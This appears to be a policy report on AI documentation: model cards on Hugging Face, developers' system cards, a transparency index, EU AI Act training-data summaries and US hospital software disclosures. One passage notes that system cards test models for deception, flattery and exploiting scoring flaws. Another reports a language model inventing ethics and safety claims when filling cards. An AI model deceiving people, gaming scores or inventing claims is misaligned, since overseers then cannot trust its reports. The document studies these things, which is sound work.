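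Two of these results fit the vendor's calculation well. Close surveillance raises the chance of discovery, and a facility with a poor record probably has more expensive work to do. The result on threats is harder to fit, because a threat should raise the expected penalty for breaking a promise. Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation relies on an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply, which a threat can undermine. A facility under threat may also make the promise mainly to get the regulator to go away. But regulators probably threaten worse offenders more often, so some of the difference may reflect which facilities they threatened.

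These findings support part of the aspirational view, since some organisations did act on voluntary promises. But they did so more often when they were closely watched, and the organisations that most needed to improve were the least reliable. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

### What the two views predict for AI documents

If companies write AI documents mainly to satisfy outsiders, they are likely to leave out whatever is difficult to find out or embarrassing to admit. Sections on a product's purpose would be full, because marketing staff can supply the text, while sections on error rates, test conditions and known failures would be blank or vague. The completed FactSheets fit this pattern, but they would also fit the aspirational view if the vendors were still building up their testing. Under that view, we would expect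 companies to at least make specific commitments to do the missing work, which readers could later hold them to.

A blank section doesn't reveal why a company left it blank. A small developer, for example, may not know how to measure bias. Comparing sections helps to separate the possible reasons. A vendor that already knows when its product fails can write that down quickly, so leaving out known failures suggests reluctance to admit them. A large independent evaluation is expensive, but a vendor with a good product would benefit from publishing one, so its absence may only reflect the cost.

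The two views differ more clearly about what should happen over time. If stated aspirations lead companies to improve their practice, a test promised in one year's document should appear with results a year or two later, and thin sections should become more detailed. If the documents are mostly for show, they should become longer and more polished while the same sections stay thin. Researchers have to follow the same companies to tell which is happening, because average quality can fall when careless newcomers adopt a form, even if every earlier adopter is improving.

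The effect of inspection should depend on what the inspector checks. A reviewer who only checks that every box contains text gives companies a reason to write more, but no reason to test more. A reviewer who asks for test records or reruns a test makes it riskier to skip the work, so both the decoupling account and the aspirational view predict that practice will improve. If AI developers resemble the factories Short and Toffel studied, companies with poor track records should improve least. Without inspection, the decoupling account predicts little change, while the aspirational view predicts some improvement wherever staff or outside critics can use the document to press for it.

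Even a thorough inspection can fail to reduce means–ends decoupling. If inspectors check only whether companies followed the form, companies will run the listed tests more faithfully, but the tests will not predict harm any better.

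## Model cards and system cards

Developers have posted more than a million model cards on Hugging Face, so there is more evidence of how people use this form than for any other AI template document. The idea came from older industries. In 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets* followed the example of electronics manufacturers, which supply a datasheet with each component. Later that year, a team led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed the model card, which also borrowed from nutrition labels on food.

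The original template has nine sections, which Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, set out with their subheadings:

- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact.
- **Intended use:** the main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors:** characteristics that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera.
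- **Metrics:** the performance measures, and any threshold at which a score becomes a decision.
- **Evaluation data:** the test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them.
- **Training data:** the same for the data from which the model learned.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor separately and for factors in combination.
- **Ethical considerations.**
- **Caveats and recommendations.**

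The quantitative analyses section requires the most work from a developer. A face recognition model that is 95% accurate overall may be much less accurate for a small group, so a developer who has computed only the overall figure must run more tests to complete the section.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which built the card into its site. A card there is a text file that begins with a block of standard fields. The site shows the text as the front page of the model's repository, the folder that holds its files, so visitors usually see the card first. The fields record the model's task, licence, languages and datasets, and people use them to search for a suitable model, as Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues explain in *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*.

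This design gives developers a reason to have a card and fill in the search fields, but much less reason to write about risks, because a model with nothing under "Limitations" is just as easy to find. Even the search fields are often empty. Hugging Face grew from about half a million models in February 2024 to more than 1.4 million in March 2025. Suryani and colleagues found that about a third of the models or fewer stated a licence. Almost half had no recorded downloads, so many uploaders may not expect anyone to look for their models.

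### What developers had filled in by 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of what model cards contain. It covered all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software searched each card for words associated with the usual sections, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

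| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The percentages are rough because a keyword search can miss a section with an unusual name and count one that is nearly empty. But the gap between the training section and the others is too large for these errors to explain. Among the most popular models, developers were also far more likely to explain how to cite their work, which brings them credit, than to describe its limitations.

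Many of the completed sections contained little. Liang and colleagues used topic modelling, a method that groups sentences by subject, and detected test results in 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The results were usually averages over a whole test set, which can hide errors that affect particular groups.

Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model was not meant for production use, compared with 11.6% across all cards. A disclaimer may protect the developer without showing when the model fails. Some limitations sections may also lack detail because they are hard to write. In Hugging Face's user research, people named limitations and uses as the hardest parts of a card.

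Most sections were becoming less common, while those on training and environmental impact were becoming more common. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may reflect newcomers writing short cards rather than established developers losing interest. Environmental sections became more common mainly because of two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. These tools produced 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Developers working without them wrote the other 97, which appeared in 0.3% of all cards.

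### An experiment with downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone:

*effect = change in models given a card − change in models left alone*

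Subtracting the change in the comparison models' downloads removes the effect of anything that affected all models, such as a busy week on the site. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the later batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the earlier batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards made no visible difference.

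The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of both batches, and any general dip should also have appeared in the comparison models. It is safer to treat the result as mixed, and the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, leaves the experiment out.

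Even a clear rise in downloads would reveal little about safety, because people may have come for the instructions on how to run the model and skipped the warnings. The experiment also could not detect any effect on the developers, since someone else wrote the cards. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and came to roughly 600 words, so writing time is unlikely to be what keeps developers from reporting test results.

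### House styles

Most cards for popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now mention safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found safety-specific fields in the cards for 376 of the 500 most downloaded (75.2%). This figure can't be compared with the 17.4% of cards that had a limitations section in 2022, because the 2022 figure also covers obscure models.

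Information security came up in 288 cards; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256; and harmful bias in 183. These are keyword counts, so a card can be counted without reporting any tests. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested it or what went wrong.

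The amount of safety content depended on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. In 2022 the most popular models had fuller cards than the average model, but that comparison included tens of thousands of models with hardly any users. Among popular models, greater popularity seems to make no difference.

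These house styles suggest that organisations copy their own earlier cards, much as law firms reuse their own contracts. Toma and colleagues found cards from the same organisation so similar that they sampled only one from each. They also excluded modified versions of existing models, whose cards often extend the original developer's. Copying from the original card saves effort, but its safety results may not hold for the modified version. Because cards are copied, persuading a handful of large developers to report their tests properly could improve hundreds of widely used cards.

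### Fuller cards, judged more strictly

When people grade cards on content rather than length, the main weakness is a lack of detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* classed each subject in its 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. It says safety-critical categories often fall below 50%, but most of its figures are higher. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, and about 60% each covered bias and out-of-scope uses. Only interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings) was rare, at about 20%. Many of the cards that covered these subjects did so superficially.

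The same cards used 947 different section names. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 names and information on evaluation under 52. Developers adopted the idea of the card without keeping its headings, which makes it much harder to compare two models.

Toma and colleagues picked 48 cards with at least 1,000 words each from the 1,000 models that ranked highest for likes and downloads, and sorted the text under the original template's headings. Nineteen of the 48 had nothing on out-of-scope uses and 13 had nothing on ethics. Forty-four had no results for combinations of factors, which were the hardest part of the template and the results Mitchell's team most wanted to see. These are some of the fullest cards on the site, so even a long card can still leave out those results.

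*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It lists 43 things that a developer should document, taken mainly from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, and checks ten cards for them. Five cards that earlier researchers had praised covered 13 of the 43 between them, and five for models trending on Hugging Face covered 11. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how users could get reasons for the model's outputs.

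Some of the shortfall comes from the form, since the original model card proposal itself covers only 20 of the 43 items, and some comes from how demanding the list is. One item covers how the developer logs users' interactions, which matters little for a model that people run on their own computers. Ten cards are also a small sample. Still, the developers described their models' capabilities at length and the risks only briefly, which fits the suggestion by Puhlfürß and colleagues that developers may see cards as marketing.

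### When a language model fills in the card

A language model can write a card in minutes. Toma and colleagues tested whether one could fill the empty sections in cards for the same 48 models. They removed the existing cards and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the other files in each repository, along with any published paper. They told it to cite a source for everything and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain an answer.

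Across 32 subsections, the human-written cards had 512 blanks and the generated ones had 530, but the blanks were in different places. Gemini could often find technical details that the developers had left out. The number of cards with nothing on how the developer had prepared the training data fell from 20 to 7. But 12 of the generated cards had no caveats, compared with 3 of the human-written ones, and the number with nothing on ethics rose from 13 to 15. Developers often know about weaknesses that they have not recorded outside the card, and software can't recover these from the files.

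Twenty-six of the 48 generated cards contained no detected errors, and the others had between one and three faulty subsections each. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. However, language models did the checking, and one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards. The judges also compared the text only with the repository's files, so a card that repeated an exaggerated accuracy claim from a developer's paper would count as correct. The models the cards described were also unusually well documented, since a typical upload has no accompanying paper.

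In a separate test, the researchers asked an earlier Gemini model to move the text of the original cards under standard headings without adding anything. It kept a median of 93.8% of the information, but it added or misread something in 10.2% of the subsections. The rate was 31.2% for ethical considerations and also for intended users. In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section as if they described the model. In another, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never made. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But invented text about ethics is especially harmful because it hides a gap that readers could see and ask about if the section were blank.

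None of this measures how writing a card affects its author, which may be the most important thing that automatic writing changes. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, developers noticed ethical problems while they worked through the headings themselves. A developer who presses a button and skims the result has much less chance to notice them. Automatic writing could therefore make cards more useful to readers while no longer prompting developers to think about these problems.

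Whether software improves a model card depends on what the software does. Most of the environmental sections in 2022 came from tools that track a model's emissions during training. These tools could add a measurement that few developers would have made, which is more useful than prose about sustainability. Testing software could similarly run a standard set of safety tests and put the results straight into the card, leaving the developer to write the caveats. The entries marked "Insufficient information" could serve as a list of questions for the developer to answer before release.

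### The longer documents of leading developers

Leading developers often publish a system card, a longer report on a new release that covers safety tests and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta argued that risk arises in the whole system, including the data and the product built around a model. For instance, a chatbot can be safer than its underlying model because of its filters, or more dangerous because it has access to email or a web browser.

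The name "system card" covers very different documents. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users such things as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic are technical reports on new models. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" with similar content, and Google mostly uses the term "model card". Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the lack of a common structure makes it hard for buyers to compare products.

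These documents cover much more than an ordinary model card. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 describes attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave, as well as tests for biological risk, hacking ability, deception and flattery. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 includes the risks of letting the model act on its own, studies of its inner workings, and investigations of whether it exploits flaws in how tasks are scored. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to manipulation and dangerous uses, while Meta's for Llama 4 gives more space to environmental impact and safeguards.

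Thousands of developers use the model card's format but often leave out its safety content. A few companies, by contrast, publish a great deal of safety content in system cards, but each decides which tests to report and how. Without a shared template, a company can drop an awkward test from its next system card and no empty heading will show that it is missing.

Timing also matters, because customers begin to rely on a model the day it comes out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which grades major AI companies on what they disclose, provides the best evidence on late and missing results. It awarded one of its points only to companies that had tested their main model for risks before release and published the results when it came out. Four of the 13 companies earned that point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google (Gemini 2.5), Meta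 (Llama 4) and xAI (Grok 3) did not.

All of these models reached the public anyway. Meanwhile, 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability results help sell a product, while published risks may expose a company to lawsuits.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers separately score every company on every indicator, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The companies can then contest the scores or supply more information.

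The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Some of the detailed scores, given here as the percentage of available points, show which subjects the companies prefer to discuss:

| Company | Properties of training data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
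| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 15% | 26% | 32% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish the most detailed system cards, do well on risks and safeguards but disclose nothing about the size or make-up of their training data. This makes their published test results harder to interpret, because a model may do well on a test if the questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training and test data overlapped. Outsiders could rerun the risk tests of only one company, IBM.

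The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of its sharp fall in 2025 may come from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. Six companies that had taken part before lost between 2 and 37 points each, which the new entrants can't explain but the stricter indicators might.

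Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Mistral, which had the largest fall, was among those that stopped, so the researchers had to search for its disclosures themselves and may have missed some.

These scores depend heavily on what the scorers ask. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to grade public documents on a list that gives most weight to safety, and put xAI among the best developers, at around 80%. The index gave the company 14 out of 100 and no points for risks. The gap may be partly because xAI published more about its later models than about Grok 3, the model in the index. But the two scales also measure different things, and a company could truthfully advertise whichever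 result it preferred. Neither scale checks whether the disclosures are true, so a high score is evidence only that a company has provided the information requested.

### What a form with gaps is good for

Defenders of cards can use much of this criticism as an argument for having them. Nobody could have counted the missing limitations sections without a convention that cards include one. The 44 cards without results for combined groups look complete on their own, and readers can see the gap only by comparing them with the original template. In this view, a standard form is worth having even when most people fill it in badly, because it lets others point out what is missing.

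Comparing cards is also getting cheaper. Their varied section names are a nuisance for human readers, but the automated grading in *AI Transparency Atlas* covered 50 models for less than three dollars. For six of the companies in the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their own team's search for information. On average, the agent missed information the team had found on 8 indicators and found additional information on 13. People still had to remove irrelevant results, but a city or small company that could never have read a hundred cards can now search them for a particular test.

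Ordinary users don't seem to respond strongly to missing safety information. If they avoided models with thin safety documentation, better-documented models should tend to be more popular, but among the top 500 they aren't. A modest effect could be hard to see there, since people mostly choose a model for its abilities, size or price. The later batch in the download experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect, but the earlier batch doesn't support one.

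Direct, persistent questioning appears to work better. In 2024, the index's researchers asked companies to fill in a report covering every indicator, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Some companies set up internal procedures to do this. In 2025, discussions with the researchers raised a company's score by an average of 9.7 points, although part of the increase came from clarifying what the company had already published. The new disclosures in 2024 were mostly about computing power, the workers who prepare data, and usage policies. Making this information public is valuable, but the companies already had it, and the disclosures don't show that any company ran a safety test it would otherwise have skipped.

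The pressure of a public ranking also seems to weaken once a company is no longer near the bottom. Amazon's score rose from 12 in 2023 to 39 in 2025, close to the average. That put it in the middle of the ranking with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the index, similarly concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities. Readers who can withhold a contract or a licence have more leverage than a ranking does. American agencies have asked suppliers for model cards, and American rules have called for them for some hospital software.

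## Disclosure forms required by law in Europe and in American hospital software

Developers who fill in a voluntary form can skip whatever they find awkward. Two recent laws make it possible to check whether a legal duty, with penalties for refusing, leaves them less choice. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. Most of these summaries are vague or incomplete. In the United States, a federal rule has required companies that sell certified hospital software to describe any predictive tools in it under 31 headings since January 2025. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026 because the government concluded that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions.

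### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act calls for "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content that went into training a model. Its main purpose is to help outsiders enforce rights they already have, such as copyright, rather than to help customers choose a model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published the template on 24 July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page Word document with three sections:

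- **General information** identifies the developer and the model, and gives the broad types of training data, such as text or images.
- **List of data sources** has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from the company's own users, synthetic data (which other AI models generate), and anything else.
- **Data processing** covers how the developer respected legal limits on mining text and data, and how it removed illegal content.

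Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a model learned from its articles. A list of the websites the developer scraped could answer that directly. If the developer used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, the newspaper could search the archive for its own pages, but only if it knew which version the developer used. The name of the developer's crawler, the program that collects pages, would let the newspaper block it in future. Without any of these details, the newspaper learns little more than that the developer used the web.

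The template was a compromise. The campaign group Open Future had proposed a stricter version, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it objected that the AI Office had accepted broad ranges instead of exact dataset sizes. Developers have to list only the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that companies were unsure what even that requirement covered.

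The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

### A second form for officials and business customers

Besides the public summary, the Act requires developers to keep technical records for the authorities and to give information about their models to companies that build products on them. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, includes a standard Model Documentation Form for recording this information. The form covers the model's design, size, licence, intended uses, training methods and training data, as well as the computing power and energy used to train it.

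Each item on the form has one or more designated readers. Companies that build on the model receive the items meant for them. The AI Office receives its items only when it requests them, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

A developer may tell a regulator things in confidence that it would never tell competitors, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions and impose fines. But nobody outside the AI Office can see the forms, so outsiders can't score them or tell how many developers complete them properly. Some developers also don't use the form. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the code's safety chapter but chose not to sign its transparency chapter. xAI still has the same duties under the Act, but it can keep its records in another format.

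### How researchers grade the public summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They break the template down into 242 small checks. For example, a developer's name and contact details are separate checks. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient, and nothing if it is missing or unusable. They weight the points by importance, so specific details about data sources count for more than general remarks.

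Every summary receives two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. The researchers ignore questions that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data isn't marked down for omitting details about it. They count optional questions to reward developers who answer them, so a mediocre grade does not prove a breach of the law.

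The grades are less precise than they look. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result. Having two people score separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on judgement. The overall scores also do not quite match the method the paper describes. Bielik, a Polish model, averages 83% for usefulness across the sections that apply to it, but its published total is 71%. A half-grade difference between two companies therefore means little, though the gap between an A and a D is too wide for these problems to explain.

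The grades also cannot establish that a summary is true. The researchers can spot contradictions and compare a summary with public information, but they have no access to the training data.

### Eighty summaries in a year

In January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press in March, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing using the template.

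Some large developers had instead put a short passage on training data in their other documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories such as data the company acquires in the course of its business, data from its workforce and synthetic data.

Four smaller developers had completed the template by then: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The researchers also graded a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but did not carry its title. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. The document reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" where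 the template has a question about the use of public data.

Most large developers published their first summaries between March and August. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and about 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 as missing.

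This is good evidence that enforcement increases adoption. The legal duty and the template were the same in August as in January, but the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine companies. The growth also continued after August. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the December list also included ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number of missing ones more than doubled. On both dates, available summaries made up roughly two-thirds of the lab's combined count of available and missing ones. New models keep arriving, and the lab may be getting better at noticing models without a summary. It may also have overlooked some summaries in August because developers put them in many places. The December total includes 20 from Microsoft, some of them for models as old as Phi-1 and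 Phi-2, which the company did not have to document until 2027.

### Small developers get the best grades

By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Only ten received a B or better for both transparency and usefulness. These came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, and none came from the companies with the most widely used models.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
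|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The effort of writing a summary can't explain the large companies' lower grades, because they have far more lawyers and engineers than Pleias or OpenLLM France. Developers differ much more in what they risk by disclosing their data. A developer that trains only on well-known public datasets can name them at little risk. Bria AI reports that it uses only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little detail about that. A company that has scraped much of the web and names the sites may give evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The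 high grades therefore show that developers can complete the template, but not that every developer could do so with as little risk.

A company that hasn't published a summary may still be open about its training data. In the 2025 transparency index run by Wan and colleagues, IBM earned every available point for disclosing the properties of its training data. Yet the tracker lists four IBM models without a summary and none with one. IBM may have published similar information elsewhere, but a copyright holder who relies on the official form would not find it.

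The grades also suggest that each company writes its summaries to a house style. All six OpenAI summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, got the same pair of grades. Later summaries show only slight signs of improvement. Microsoft's summaries for two versions of its image model got a D+ for usefulness, and its summary for the next version got a C. The Swiss AI Initiative met the researchers, accepted their criticisms and said it would take them into account, but its transparency grade fell from an A for its first summary to a B+ for its next. A year is a short time in which to improve, though, and some companies may have written several summaries at once.

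### Missing websites and unnamed versions

Developers most often omit the details that would be most useful to the newspaper. In August, AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not name any domains the company had scraped.

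Other answers were too vague to rely on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it used the method for the model in question. Google covered families of models in one document, even where it had trained the models quite differently, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote a separate summary for each model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol. A single summary may be enough if one is only a modified version of the other, but the lab could not tell whether it was.

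The template's section on illegal content bears most directly on safety, because a model trained on images of child sexual abuse may be able to produce more of them. The lab found no mention of removing such material, or of any other relevant measure, in xAI's summary for Grok. xAI may have taken measures, but a reader cannot tell from the summary.

Many of the documents were hard to find. Developers are supposed to publish the summary alongside the model, but OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab came across those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on one website, with an online form to guide developers through the answers. They also recommend more questions with a fixed format, and trials with the people meant to use the answers.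 A fixed format could make evasion more obvious, because it is harder to be vague in a box that accepts only the date of a Common Crawl version than in a paragraph about web data.

The lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Box-ticking suggests indifference, which may be too simple an explanation, because the omissions match what a careful lawyer would advise a company to leave out during a wave of copyright lawsuits. The motive matters for enforcement because clearer guidance could help a developer that doesn't understand the form but would do little to persuade one that fears a lawsuit.

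### Enforcement so far

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready, and it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models.

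Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It also contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its earlier, informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

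A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or restrict its sale, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab tracker still described the AI Office as investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

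Enforcement has therefore had only a few months to improve the content of the summaries, and there is little sign yet that it has. In August the average grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. In December, 46 of the 64 graded summaries had a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 had a D+ or worse for usefulness. Improvement now depends largely on whether the AI Office treats a vague answer as a breach. If it pursues only developers that have published nothing, the rest will have little reason to improve their summaries.

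Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete summary of a dataset's contents is not enough for accountability if the practices, standards and reasons behind the dataset stay hidden. For example, two developers could list the same version of Common Crawl even though they filtered it very differently. A form could therefore be complete and accurate but have little effect on how carefully developers select training data.

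### Thirty-one facts about a hospital algorithm

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Participation is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to a letter to the department from the California Department of Justice (2026). The conditions for certification therefore affect almost the whole market.

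In late 2023, ONC finalised the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1). It covered tools that learn from past data to make predictions or recommendations, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that companies did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users information about them, called "source attributes". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

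The 31 attributes resemble an expanded model card. They include the tool's developer and funder, intended and out-of-scope uses, intended patients, known risks, training data, test methods, performance, and plans for monitoring and updates. The text had to be in plain language, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that a company could display it directly, place it behind a further menu or provide a link. The rule also required companies to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools.

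A well-known case shows how such a description might help. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a tool that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It used patients' healthcare costs to stand in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so tended to cost less, which led the tool to underestimate how ill they were. A buyer who read that the tool predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but only if the buyer thought of the question.

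ONC at first promoted the new descriptions. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the month companies had to comply, encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" One year later, under a new administration, ONC proposed to abolish the descriptions.

### The case for removing the label

ONC published the proposal, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025. ONC gave four reasons for dropping what it now called the "model card" requirements, and California's letter responds to each of them.

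ONC's first argument was that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. It said no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute. California replied that healthcare providers had told its investigators that clear information from software companies was important. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals reported that they could not see how suppliers' tools worked and relied on the suppliers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased.

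Neither side offered usage data. California's inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became compulsory, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not that they read it once they had it. ONC treated a lack of public evidence, after less than a year, as a sign that nobody was reading the attributes. A count of how often users opened them would have been far more informative than either side's argument. ONC was in a good position to get one because it already had rules under which companies report how people use certified software, although its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, records that in April 2025 it had limited this reporting to a single measure, on apps.

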